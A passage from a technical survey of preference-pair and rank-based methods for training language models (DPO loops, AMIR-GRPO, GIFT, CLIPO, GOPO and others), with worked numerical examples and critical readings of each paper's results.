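| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.37 | 0.64 |

At 66% accuracy, sampling 25 times as many answers (200 rollouts instead of 8) raises the top score by 1.3 standard deviations but true quality by only 0.3.

This kind of selection error explains why returns diminish, but it can't explain why results got worse with more samples. If the noise is normal and equally large for every answer, the pair with the best and worst scores still has the largest expected difference in true quality. Results may have got worse because reward models make larger errors on unusual answers, which makes extreme scores less reliable than moderate ones. Or the worst of 400 answers may have flaws that the policy rarely produces and learns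 little from avoiding.

Xiao and colleagues offer a version of the second explanation, arguing that as the number of samples grows, the gap between the highest and lowest rewards widens, the loss on each pair approaches zero, and little learning signal remains. Their derivation puts the reward gap into the DPO loss, but that loss uses the policy's log-probability margin instead. The argument therefore holds only if pairs with large reward gaps are also easy for the policy to separate. Their training curves support this, since pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward answers had the lowest loss of the six kinds they plotted.

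Liu and colleagues found signs that favouring top-scoring answers can exploit the ranking model's errors. In a knockout tournament, winners play again, so high-scoring answers appear in more pairs. With their eight selected summaries, adding pairs from the later rounds raised the trained model's win rate from 92.4% to 93.4% when measured by the ranking model. The win rate went from 71.9% to 71.7% when measured by the larger language model, which was not used to choose the pairs. With 64 unselected summaries, the later rounds raised the win rate by about 2 points on both measures.

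### Sampling, ranking and training in a loop

Pairs built once from the starting policy soon go out of date. As training changes the policy, they compare answers that it no longer tends to write. A common solution is to repeat the whole process:

1. Sample a group of answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score the answers with a reward model or verifier.
3. Choose preference pairs from each group.
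4. Train the policy on the pairs with DPO.
5. Go back to the first step with the trained policy.

A round can cover a single batch or tens of thousands of prompts. Short rounds keep the pairs close to what the policy currently writes, while long rounds are easier to run because sampling and training can be separate jobs. The developer must also choose a reference policy. Oh and colleagues keep the starting model as the reference throughout, which limits the policy's total drift from that model. Resetting the reference after each round limits only the drift within that round.

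The rejection sampling method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023 was an early attempt to get some of the benefit without repeating the loop, by keeping the samples that most resemble an optimised policy's answers. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest score among the answers not yet accepted. The method accepts an answer with score $r$ with probability

$$e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}.$$

A very small $\beta$ keeps only the top-scoring answers, and a very large one accepts answers regardless of score. Liu and colleagues warn that taking only the top answers relies too much on the reward model. They tested $\beta$ values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 worked best.

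In each round, *iREPO* (Le, Shu and colleagues, 2024) sampled three answers per prompt, had several small language models compare them, and trained on the strongest and weakest. Its loss differed from DPO's by fitting the log-probability margin, multiplied by $\beta$, to the log-odds that the judges preferred the stronger answer. A clearer preference therefore meant training toward a larger margin.

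iREPO trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model first on existing pairs and then for two rounds on the model's own answers. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 64.3% to 64.8% and then to 65.3%, while the repeated-DPO baseline stayed at 63.5%. With Phi-2, a smaller model, iREPO rose from 63.1% to 63.7% while repeated DPO fell from 62.5% to 62.1%. Repeating the loop therefore does not guarantee improvement, although these differences are small and the two methods used different losses.

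Sampling takes up much of the computation in each round. *BEACON* (2025) compares a fixed 16 samples per prompt with a rule that starts with three and adds more until further sampling no longer seems worthwhile, up to 16. Both versions train on the best and worst answers. Stopping early also limits how extreme those answers can be, which may be useful given Xiao and colleagues' results.

### A comparison with GRPO on selecting explanations

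*Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani, August 2026) compared pair-based training directly with GRPO. The task was to explain to a user why a recommender system had suggested a particular business. Language models wrote 40 candidate explanations in advance for each user and business, and a small model picked one. The small model's score was the similarity between its chosen explanation and a reference text, measured by BERTScore-F1.

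The table shows results on 2,958 test cases from Google Local, a dataset of business reviews, and on 300 cases from MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. PPO is Proximal Policy Optimization, and LambdaRank is an established method for learning rankings from pairwise comparisons. The DPO, GRPO and PPO scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Google Local | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaRank | 0.500 | 0.329 |
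| DPO | 0.475 | 0.294 |
| GRPO | 0.470 | 0.283 |
| PPO | 0.458 | 0.282 |

Scores varied by at most 0.003 between runs, so DPO's lead of about 0.005 over GRPO on Google Local is probably real, though small. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani explain the methods' ranking by how many labels each one uses. LambdaRank learns from the scores of all 40 candidates, while the other three, they say, learn from one sampled candidate at a time.

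That explanation fits their version of GRPO, which used all 40 rewards to normalise the advantage but updated the model on only one chosen candidate. In GRPO for language models, by contrast, every rollout in the group contributes to the update. The explanation fits DPO less well, because they trained DPO on up to 80 pairs per case, kept only pairs above a gap threshold and gave larger gaps more weight.

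LambdaRank's larger lead may also come from its type of model. LambdaRank used decision trees with 30 input features per candidate, whereas the other methods trained a neural network with about a million parameters. When Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani trained the same network to copy LambdaRank's scores, it reached only 0.482 on Google Local, which closed less than half of the gap between DPO and LambdaRank. They attribute the remaining gap to how the copying worked, but the type of model may also matter.

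The setting is also much narrower than language-model training. The candidates never changed, every candidate had a score, and the trained model wrote no text. The study is good evidence for trying a ranking method when the task is to choose from a fixed, fully scored list, but it provides little evidence about whether preference pairs improve on GRPO when the policy writes its own answers.

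## Adding a preference loss to reinforcement learning

Preference pairs can train a policy on their own, as in the loops described above, or they can be used to add a loss to GRPO training, as in Yari and Koto's AMIR-GRPO. That method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by one to two points, but the experiments don't show that the pairwise comparisons caused the improvement.

### How AMIR-GRPO works

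Each training step starts as an ordinary GRPO step and then reuses the same answers:

1. Sample eight answers to each prompt from the current policy, score them, and calculate the GRPO objective.
2. Collect every pair (i, j) in the group for which $r_i - r_j > \delta$, where $\delta$ is the gap threshold.
3. For each answer, find its average log-probability per token under the policy, and subtract the same average under the reference policy. Call the result $\bar d(y)$.
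4. Calculate the margin of each pair, $\bar m_{ij} = \bar d(y_i) - \bar d(y_j)$, where answer i has the higher reward.
5. Average $\log \sigma(\beta \bar m_{ij})$ over all pairs in the batch, multiply by a weight $\lambda$, and add the result to the GRPO objective.

With S as the set of all pairs in the batch, training maximises

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} \log \sigma(\beta\, \bar m_{ij}).$$

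An implementation must keep the sign of the margin. If it used the absolute value, the loss would fall as the gap between the two answers grew, even if the policy favoured the rejected one.

The weight $\lambda$ changes during training. After each batch, Yari and Koto measure the preference term's share of the total objective. They scale $\lambda$ up if the share is below a target range and down if it is above.

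The size of a term is a poor guide to its effect on the policy. On the first update after sampling, every probability ratio is 1 and the advantages in each group sum to zero, so the reward part of the GRPO objective is zero, although its gradient is not. The preference loss on each pair, however, starts at about 0.69. To balance the two terms, a developer would do better to compare the sizes of their gradients.

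### The loss on one pair from example B

In example B, the best and worst answers are rollouts 1 and 8, with scores of 2.1 and −3.0. Suppose they have 200 and 300 tokens, and that partway through training the log-probability of rollout 1 has risen by 0.02 per token relative to the reference policy, while that of rollout 8 has fallen by 0.03. The margin per token is then 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The original DPO margin, which sums over tokens, would be 200 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.03 = 13.

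| Margin | β | Margin × β | Loss | Weight σ(−βm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.499 |
| Per token | 10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Summed | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.241 | 0.214 |

A $\beta$ of 0.1, which is common for ordinary DPO, is too small for a per-token margin. The weight on each pair stays near one half even after the policy has clearly separated the answers, so all pairs count almost equally. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly requires a much larger $\beta$.

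With $\beta$ = 10, the pair pushes the average log-probability of rollout 1 up and that of rollout 8 down, each with a strength of 10 × 0.378 = 3.78 before multiplying by $\lambda$ and dividing by the number of pairs. Because each average divides by the rollout's length, the push per token is 0.019 upward for rollout 1 and 0.013 downward for rollout 8.

### Results on seven benchmarks

Yari and Koto trained three instruction-tuned models (two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Gemma 3) on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then sampled eight answers to each test question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The table shows pass@1 in per cent, with GRPO before the arrow and AMIR-GRPO after it.

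| Benchmark | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 → 83.4 | 90.4 → 90.2 | 86.2 → 86.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 4.2 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 5.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.4 → 27.0 | 36.2 → 36.4 | 22.2 → 22.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 → 32.8 | 45.0 → 47.8 | 29.4 → 35.0 |
| MinervaMath | 25.2 → 26.3 | 35.2 → 35.9 | 20.9 → 21.9 |
| AQUA-RAT | 52.6 → 54.0 | 59.0 → 60.0 | 50.8 → 51.9 |
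| LiveMathBench | 19.0 → 23.1 | 27.4 → 30.2 | 13.9 → 15.8 |

The average gains were 1.5, 1.3 and 1.8 points. Both Qwen models got slightly worse on GSM8K, the only benchmark that matches the training data, but every model improved on every other benchmark. The gains were larger at pass@4, averaging 3.1, 2.4 and 3.0 points.

The largest gains are on small tests. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, each sampled eight times, so the smaller Qwen model's rise from 0.8% to 2.1% means five correct answers out of 240 instead of two. Gemma's gain of 5.6 points on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 is about 18 more correct answers out of 320. On OlympiadBench, MinervaMath and AQUA-RAT, which have more questions, the gains range from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

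They also added the preference loss to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates and clips probability ratios for whole answers instead of single tokens. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@1 rose on all six benchmarks, by 0.2 to 4.1 points.

This consistency is the best evidence for the method, but it is weaker than it looks because one lucky training run can raise a model's scores on several benchmarks at once. The results amount to four comparisons between training runs, three with GRPO and one with GSPO. All four favour the preference loss, but Yari and Koto report no repeated runs with different random seeds.

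The choice of $\beta$ makes the size of the gain somewhat uncertain. The smaller Qwen model did best with low values, the larger one with moderate values and Gemma with higher ones. On AIME and LiveMathBench, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with larger values. Yari and Koto measured these differences on the test benchmarks. If they also used them to choose the settings for their main results, part of the gain comes from picking the best of several runs.

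The preference loss adds fairly little computation. GRPO with a drift penalty already computes each answer's log-probability under both the policy and the reference policy, so the extra work is mainly arithmetic on those values. Peak memory rose by 3.0 GiB for the larger Qwen model and for Gemma, and by 4.9 GiB for the smaller Qwen model. Yari and Koto also report "average temporal overheads" of 11.4%, 9.1% and 37.5%, which could mean either longer training or higher memory use averaged over the run.

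### Does the method solve new problems?

Yari and Koto say that AMIR-GRPO solves problems that neither the original model nor the GRPO-trained model can solve. They tested this on AMC 2023 with the smaller Qwen model, counting a question as solvable if at least one of 16 answers was correct. Their percentages match a total of 34 solvable questions:

| Solved by | Share of solvable questions | Number of questions |
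|---|---|---|
| All three models | 70.6% | 24 |
| Original model and AMIR-GRPO | 11.8% | 4 |
| AMIR-GRPO only | 8.8% | 3 |
| Original model and GRPO | 2.9% | 1 |
| GRPO and AMIR-GRPO | 2.9% | 1 |
| Original model only | 2.9% | 1 |
| GRPO only | 0% | 0 |

The claim that AMIR-GRPO solves new problems is based on three questions. A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the original model may well have been able to solve them too. AMIR-GRPO solved four questions that the original model missed and missed two that the original model solved, which is no real evidence of new abilities.

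The comparison with GRPO is more convincing. AMIR-GRPO solved seven questions that GRPO missed and missed one that GRPO solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The original model solved 30 questions, GRPO solved 26, and AMIR-GRPO solved 32, so the preference loss may help the policy keep abilities that GRPO training weakens.

On LiveMathBench, the average gap in per-token log-probability between Gemma's correct and wrong answers was 2.7 times as large after AMIR-GRPO as after GRPO. The added loss trains the model to widen almost exactly this gap, so the result shows that the loss worked but doesn't show that the model reasons better.

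### Length bias

GRPO divides by length, so each token of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. Yari and Koto say their preference term reduces this bias by strengthening the penalty on long, low-reward answers. But the term also divides by length, as the example above showed. If two rejected answers appear in equally weighted pairs, each token of a 1,000-token answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token answer, just as in GRPO.

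The measured effect on length is small. On AIME 2025, the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers averaged 748 tokens after GRPO and 739 after AMIR-GRPO, a difference of about 1%. On AMC 2023, the larger model's wrong answers averaged 781 tokens after GRPO and 759 after AMIR-GRPO, a difference of about 3%. During training, AMIR-GRPO made the smaller model's responses much shorter but the larger model's longer.

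Yari and Koto could reply that the weights change during training. If the policy's per-token preference for a long bad answer falls slowly, that answer's pairs keep small margins and therefore large weights. This could partly offset the division by length, but only if $\beta$ is large enough for the weights to vary. Comparing the current version with one that sums log-probabilities over tokens would test this directly.

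### Would a larger GRPO step do the same?

For binary rewards, a pair loss initially moves the policy in the same direction as GRPO on each prompt, so adding one could simply move the policy further. Yari and Koto do not report the natural control, a GRPO run that moves the policy as far as AMIR-GRPO does. They varied only $\beta$.

A higher learning rate is only part of that control. Yari and Koto used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, so doubling the whole objective would barely change the steps. The preference term can move the policy further for other reasons. It has no clipping, so it can still have a gradient on tokens where clipping has reduced GRPO's gradient to zero. It also pushes the policy harder away from the reference policy without strengthening the drift penalty. A fair comparison would also include GRPO runs with looser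 clipping and a weaker penalty.

There are two good reasons to think the pair loss does more than move the policy further in GRPO's direction. First, the rewards in these experiments combined correctness with format and calibration, so the pair loss did not point in exactly GRPO's direction. Second, moving further in that direction would probably concentrate the policy on fewer kinds of answer, whereas AMIR-GRPO improved pass@4 more than pass@1. Yari and Koto also found that Gemma's answers after AMIR-GRPO varied more in the probability the model assigned them, although they checked only six questions.

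An experiment with the correctness reward alone would remove pairs in which both answers are wrong and help show whether comparing right answers with wrong ones adds anything to GRPO.

### Why sorted labels push the margin up without limit

When people label pairs, they sometimes disagree, and the disagreements limit how far training separates two kinds of answer. Suppose people prefer one answer to another with probability p. The average DPO loss on that pair is

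$$-p \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\beta m),$$

which is smallest when

$$\beta m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If people prefer the first answer 90% of the time, the best value of $\beta m$ is 2.2. Above that value, the loss on the minority labels grows faster than the loss on the majority labels shrinks.

Sorting by reward removes the disagreement because the higher-scoring answer is always preferred, so p is 1 and the best margin is infinite. In example B, rollout 1 beats rollout 2 by 0.2 points, and the loss keeps pushing them apart however large their margin becomes, though the push weakens as the margin grows.

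In AMIR-GRPO, the drift penalty helps keep the margin finite. The penalty keeps growing as the two answers separate, while the preference loss can't fall below zero, so at some point further separation raises the penalty by more than it lowers the preference loss. Sampling new answers at each step also helps, because the policy doesn't train on the same pair for long. The margin is more likely to grow without limit when a developer trains repeatedly on a fixed set of pairs or removes the drift penalty. The margin can also grow while both answers become less likely, which a later section covers.

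### Soft labels and squared losses

One remedy is to replace the certain label with a probability. If the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the developer can set $p = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ in the loss above. The best margin then satisfies

$$\beta m = r_i - r_j.$$

This is the same relationship that the best policy satisfies when training maximises reward minus a drift penalty, as in the derivation of DPO.

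Another remedy is to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - r_j - \beta m)^2$, which has the same target. iREPO's loss, described in the previous section, is similar but takes its targets from the judges' preferences. The table shows the push on two pairs from example B under each loss, without the common factor $\beta$. A negative number means the loss moves the answers closer together.

| βm | Hard label, either pair | Soft label, rollouts 1 and 2 | Soft label, rollouts 1 and 8 | Squared loss, rollouts 1 and 2 | Squared loss, rollouts 1 and 8 |
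|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.11 | −1.8 | 3.1 |
| 5.1 | 0.01 | −0.44 | 0 | −4.9 | 0 |

With soft labels, the nearly tied pair has little influence at the start, while the clear pair gets almost the same push as under hard labels. The push on a pair never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of one extreme score. With the squared loss, the initial push is proportional to the reward gap, as in GRPO, so the squared loss is more sensitive to a mistaken score of −3.0.

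Soft labels are unreliable if the reward model exaggerates its gaps, because its probabilities will be too close to 0 or 1. The developer can instead set p using the audit described earlier. If people agree with the reward on 70% of pairs with a certain gap, p can be set to 0.7 for those pairs, which gives a target of 0.85 for $\beta m$. This is the better choice for binary rewards, where the number 1 has no probabilistic meaning.

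### GIFT: matching reward gaps within a group

*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) applies a squared loss to whole groups during reinforcement learning. For each answer, it calculates the reward and the log-probability difference $d(y)$, summed over tokens. It standardises both within the group, as GRPO does with rewards alone. The standardised rewards are the advantages $A_i$, and the standardised log-probability differences are $\hat A_i$. Training minimises the average of $(A_i - \hat A_i)^2$.

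GIFT does not build pairs, but its loss is also a sum over them. If $s$ and $\hat s$ are the standard deviations of the rewards and of the log-probability differences,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (A_i - \hat A_i)^2 = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j}\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{s}-\frac{m_{ij}}{\hat s}\right)^2.$$

The loss is therefore zero when every margin in the group is proportional to its reward gap. Standardising removes both the constant $\beta$ and the term $Z(x)$, which cannot be computed, from the DPO derivation. Wang proves that a policy has zero loss exactly when it maximises reward minus a drift penalty of some strength, which can differ between prompts.

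That result fixes the proportions between margins but not their overall size. In example B, the loss is zero if each $d(y)$ is half the answer's score, which gives a margin of 2.55 between the first and last answers. It is also zero if each $d(y)$ is ten times the score, which gives a margin of 51. Unlike a loss with hard labels, GIFT stops changing the margins once their proportions are right, but it does not limit how far the policy drifts. Wang acknowledges that the theorem does not determine which of these policies training will reach. At the start of training, all the log-probability differences are zero, so an implementation needs some way to avoid dividing by zero.

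Wang compared GIFT with GRPO on models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. On GSM8K and MATH, models trained with GIFT learned faster and had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. When rewards came from a reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GIFT reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.3% for GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 61.4% with GIFT and 53.1% with GRPO.

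Those are large gains, but with the smaller model, GIFT's responses were nearly twice as long as GRPO's, so the result depends heavily on AlpacaEval's length correction. On Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark, GIFT had a style-controlled score of 15.3 with the larger model, compared with 7.7 for GRPO. With the smaller model, GIFT scored 3.0 and GRPO scored 3.2. GIFT also removes clipping and changes how the update handles length, so these experiments do not isolate the benefit of matching reward gaps.

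### Listwise losses with bounded targets

A loss over the whole group can also set a fixed target for each answer. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, developed such a method, Diffusion LAIR, for image generators. It gives each of N candidates a weight based on its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N}.$$

The weights sum to zero, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly they favour the best candidates. If $u_i$ measures how much better the model fits image i than the reference model does, the loss is

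$$-\sum_i w_i u_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i u_i^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } u_i = \frac{N w_i}{2\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. The larger it is, the smaller the targets. For a language model, $u_i$ would be the log-probability difference $d(y_i)$. With $\tau$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, the formula gives these targets for example B:

| Rollout | Score | GRPO advantage | Target for $u_i$ |
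|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −0.29 | −0.34 |
| 7 | −0.2 | −0.48 | −0.38 |
| 8 | −3.0 | −2.28 | −0.49 |

The targets keep some information about reward size, since the three close scores at the top have fairly close targets. They also limit the damage from a mistaken low score, because rollout 8's target cannot go below −0.5 no matter how low its score falls. A mistaken high score is more dangerous, because a single answer far above the rest could get a target of up to 3.5.

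Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier preference methods in generating and editing images with two Stable Diffusion models. They trained on existing sets of scored images, so the results do not show whether the loss would improve a GRPO run with a language model.

### CLIPO: rewarding similarity between correct answers

The losses above use only the rewards and the policy's probabilities. *CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds information from the policy's internal activations. It is based on the idea that correct solutions share the same logic while mistakes vary, so a correct answer that resembles other correct answers should be less likely to contain a faulty step.

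CLIPO averages the activations of the model's last layer over each answer and passes the result through a small trained layer to get a vector. For each correct answer, it randomly picks another correct answer from the group. A contrastive loss is low if the first answer's vector is more similar to the second's than to those of the rest of the group. CLIPO multiplies this loss by 0.2 and subtracts the result, capped at 0.5, from the first answer's reward. Every correct answer therefore has a reward of at least 0.5 and still outranks every wrong one. The method applies only to groups with at least two correct answers and one wrong one.

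In a group with binary rewards, CLIPO ranks the correct answers among themselves, which sorting by the verifier's rewards cannot do. But it ranks them by similarity rather than correctness, so if most of them reached the right result through the same faulty shortcut, CLIPO would favour the shortcut over an unusual but valid solution.

Cui and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K and a 7-billion-parameter one on MATH. Adding CLIPO to GRPO raised the smaller model's average over eight benchmarks from 62.1% to 63.3%, and the larger model's average over six benchmarks from 42.3% to 43.6%. Adding it to three other GRPO variants also raised their averages, by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

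Leaving the small added layer untrained removed most of the improvement over GRPO in both experiments. Raising the contrastive loss temperature from 0.02 to 0.2 lowered the second model's average to 42.1%, slightly below GRPO's.

### Bilateral context conditioning: showing the policy the opposite answers

Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, put the contrast into the prompt. They note that GRPO calculates the probability of each answer without the others in view. Their method, bilateral context conditioning, evaluates each correct answer with the group's wrong answers added to the prompt, and each wrong answer with the correct ones added. The probability ratio in the update becomes

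$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{answers of the opposite kind})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the answers. After training, the model sees only the original prompt, so the method adds no cost in use.

The extra context affects clipping because a ratio can differ from 1 before the policy has changed. If a correct answer repeats steps from the wrong ones, the added context makes those tokens much more likely, and clipping can remove their gradient. The update then concentrates on the steps that differ, which may be useful. But when a wrong answer repeats steps from the correct ones, clipping does not limit the high ratios, so training can reduce the probability of those shared, possibly valid steps more strongly. The method also depends on whether changes learned with the longer prompt carry over to the shorter one.

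Li and colleagues tested two models of about 4 billion parameters on four mathematics benchmarks. With groups of eight answers, the method improved on GRPO by 0.6 to 1.4 points for the Qwen model and 0.6 to 1.9 points for Phi-4-mini. They also added it to five GRPO variants, where most scores rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points and two fell by 0.1. They averaged scores over 32 evaluation runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from differences between training runs.

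The method is paired with a separate correction that raises GRPO's baseline when the policy already gives correct answers a higher probability than the reference policy does. The correction reduced the variance of the gradient by roughly a third, and it does not require comparing individual answers.

### WS-GRPO: training a separate preference model

Pairs from groups can also train a second model that judges unfinished answers. *WS-GRPO* (Mundada, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to discourage unnecessary reasoning. The model first learns to tell correct answers from wrong ones, with labels based only on whether the final result is correct. During reinforcement learning, it compares each partial answer with the same answer one step later. If it judges that the extra step helps, the policy earns a small additional reward, which helps indicate when to continue and when to stop.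 The method also includes a small length penalty.

This gives feedback on individual steps, but the preference model was trained on complete answers, and its labels don't show which step made an answer right or wrong. It therefore extrapolates when applied to partial answers, and can reward features that often appear in correct answers but don't help reach them.

The results show large savings in length, often at a substantial cost in accuracy:

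| Model and benchmark | GRPO accuracy | WS-GRPO accuracy | GRPO length | WS-GRPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, GSM8K | 92.4% | 85.1% | 167 tokens | 79 tokens |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, ARC (science questions) | 93.0% | 88.6% | 162 tokens | 20 tokens |

On GSM8K with the Qwen3 model, by contrast, accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.7% while answers became 22% shorter. The preference model accounts for most of the shortening. Without the length penalty, the Qwen2.5 model used only 91 tokens on GSM8K, with an accuracy of 86.1%. Giving the preference model's rewards five or ten times as much weight raised accuracy to about 88%, still more than four points below GRPO.

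WS-GRPO lengthened responses in some cases. With the Qwen3 model on CommonsenseQA, the average rose from 14 tokens for the best baseline to 43, and accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.8%. Mundada and colleagues explain that the baseline already answered in a single step, so there was nothing to shorten. WS-GRPO is worth trying when a policy's responses are far longer than necessary and some loss of accuracy is acceptable, but these results do not support using it to improve accuracy.

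## Using ranks in place of reward scores

A developer who trusts the order of a reward model's scores but not their size can keep GRPO's loss, including its clipping and drift penalty, and calculate each advantage from the answer's rank in the group. This avoids having to choose pairs or balance a pair loss against GRPO's loss.

### GOPO's evenly spaced advantages

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, proposed the simplest version, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization. The best answer gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. For the answer of rank $k$ in a group of G,

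$$A = 2 - \frac{4(k-1)}{G-1}.$$

For example B, where a reward model scored eight answers to an open-ended request, the rule gives these values:

| Rollout | Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −0.29 | −0.86 |
| 7 | −0.2 | −0.48 | −1.43 |
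| 8 | −3.0 | −2.28 | −2.00 |

Rollout 8 accounts for 37% of the total size of the advantages under GRPO, but only 22% under GOPO. Under GOPO, its score also doesn't affect the other answers' advantages, as long as the rollout still ranks last.

Like a pair loss over all pairs, ranks have the drawback of exaggerating small differences in reward. The advantages of rollouts 2 and 3 differ by 0.06 under GRPO but by 0.57 under GOPO, the same difference as between rollouts 7 and 8.

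GOPO gives each answer an advantage proportional to its wins minus its losses against the other answers in its group, so its first update has the same direction as the first update from a pair loss over all pairs. Unlike DPO's weights, these advantages do not change as the policy learns to separate the answers.

GOPO limits the size of an advantage to 2 whatever the group size, which matters more in large groups. Under GRPO, one answer that scores far from all the others in a group of $G$ answers can have an advantage as large as $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.6 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64.

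The rule assumes that no scores tie. If the software breaks ties arbitrarily, eight identical rewards still produce advantages from 2 to −2, and the policy trains on noise. Giving tied answers their average rank prevents this.

### GOPO's results and the size of its steps

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise forum posts and to chat, sampling eight answers to each of 128 prompts per step. GPT-5 compared answers from the GOPO and GRPO models after equal numbers of training steps. It picked a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the answer that won a majority of the criteria won overall. The table shows how often GOPO won at a sampling temperature of 0.5.

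| Model | Summaries, average over training | Summaries, end of training | Chat, average over training | Chat, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55% | 58% | 51% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 54% | 53% | 56% |

Equally good methods would each win 50% of the time, so GOPO has a modest advantage in summarisation and a smaller one in chat, where the smallest model shows almost none. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached higher scores with GOPO and did so earlier.

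GOPO's clearest benefit is speed. It matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half the training steps. At that point, GPT-5 preferred the GOPO model's answers to the final GRPO model's 50% to 53% of the time, so the two models were about equally good.

Larger steps could produce the same pattern. The mean squared advantage is always 1 in GRPO, and in GOPO it is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is 1.71 for groups of eight. A typical GOPO advantage is therefore about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues themselves connect GOPO's faster progress with larger gradients and a faster rise in drift from the reference policy.

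The paper did not control for this. It reports a single learning rate and compares the methods at equal numbers of steps. It did use drift to decide when to stop training the larger models, but that helps make models of different sizes comparable, not GOPO and GRPO.

An optimiser such as AdamW would cancel most of the extra 31%, but the reward term would still be stronger relative to the drift penalty, as if the developer had cut GRPO's penalty by about a quarter. A fair test would multiply GRPO's advantages by 1.31 and compare the two policies at equal drift.

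### Group preference reward shaping

A similar method has the opposite imbalance. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set an answer's reward to the share of its group, itself included, that it matches or beats. They then subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of four with no ties, the advantages are 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. These are evenly spaced, like GOPO's, but their typical size is only 0.28.

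Zhu and colleagues trained two models with groups of four answers and used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model with its starting version. REINFORCE++ also works without a second network and normalises rewards over a whole batch instead of within each group.

| Task and model | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | Group preference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 51.1% | 52.5% | 59.6% |
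| Summaries, Pythia, 2.8 billion | 65.6% | 57.6% | 66.5% |
| Dialogue, Llama 3, 8 billion | 65.4% | 55.1% | 65.7% |
| Dialogue, Pythia, 2.8 billion | 55.5% | 56.0% | 64.3% |

These gains over GRPO are larger than GOPO's, and larger advantages cannot explain them. But every method used the same drift penalty, so relative to the rewards, the penalty was about 3.6 times as strong in the rank-based runs as in the GRPO runs. GRPO's answers grew long and repetitive while their reward rose, and a stronger penalty might also have prevented that. REINFORCE++, which uses the size of the scores, came within a point of the rank-based method in two of the four tests, so normalising within small groups may cause part of GRPO's problem.

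The study's best evidence for ranks comes from varying the size of the reward model. Zhu and colleagues trained the Pythia policy with reward models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the results varied less with group preference rewards than with either alternative.

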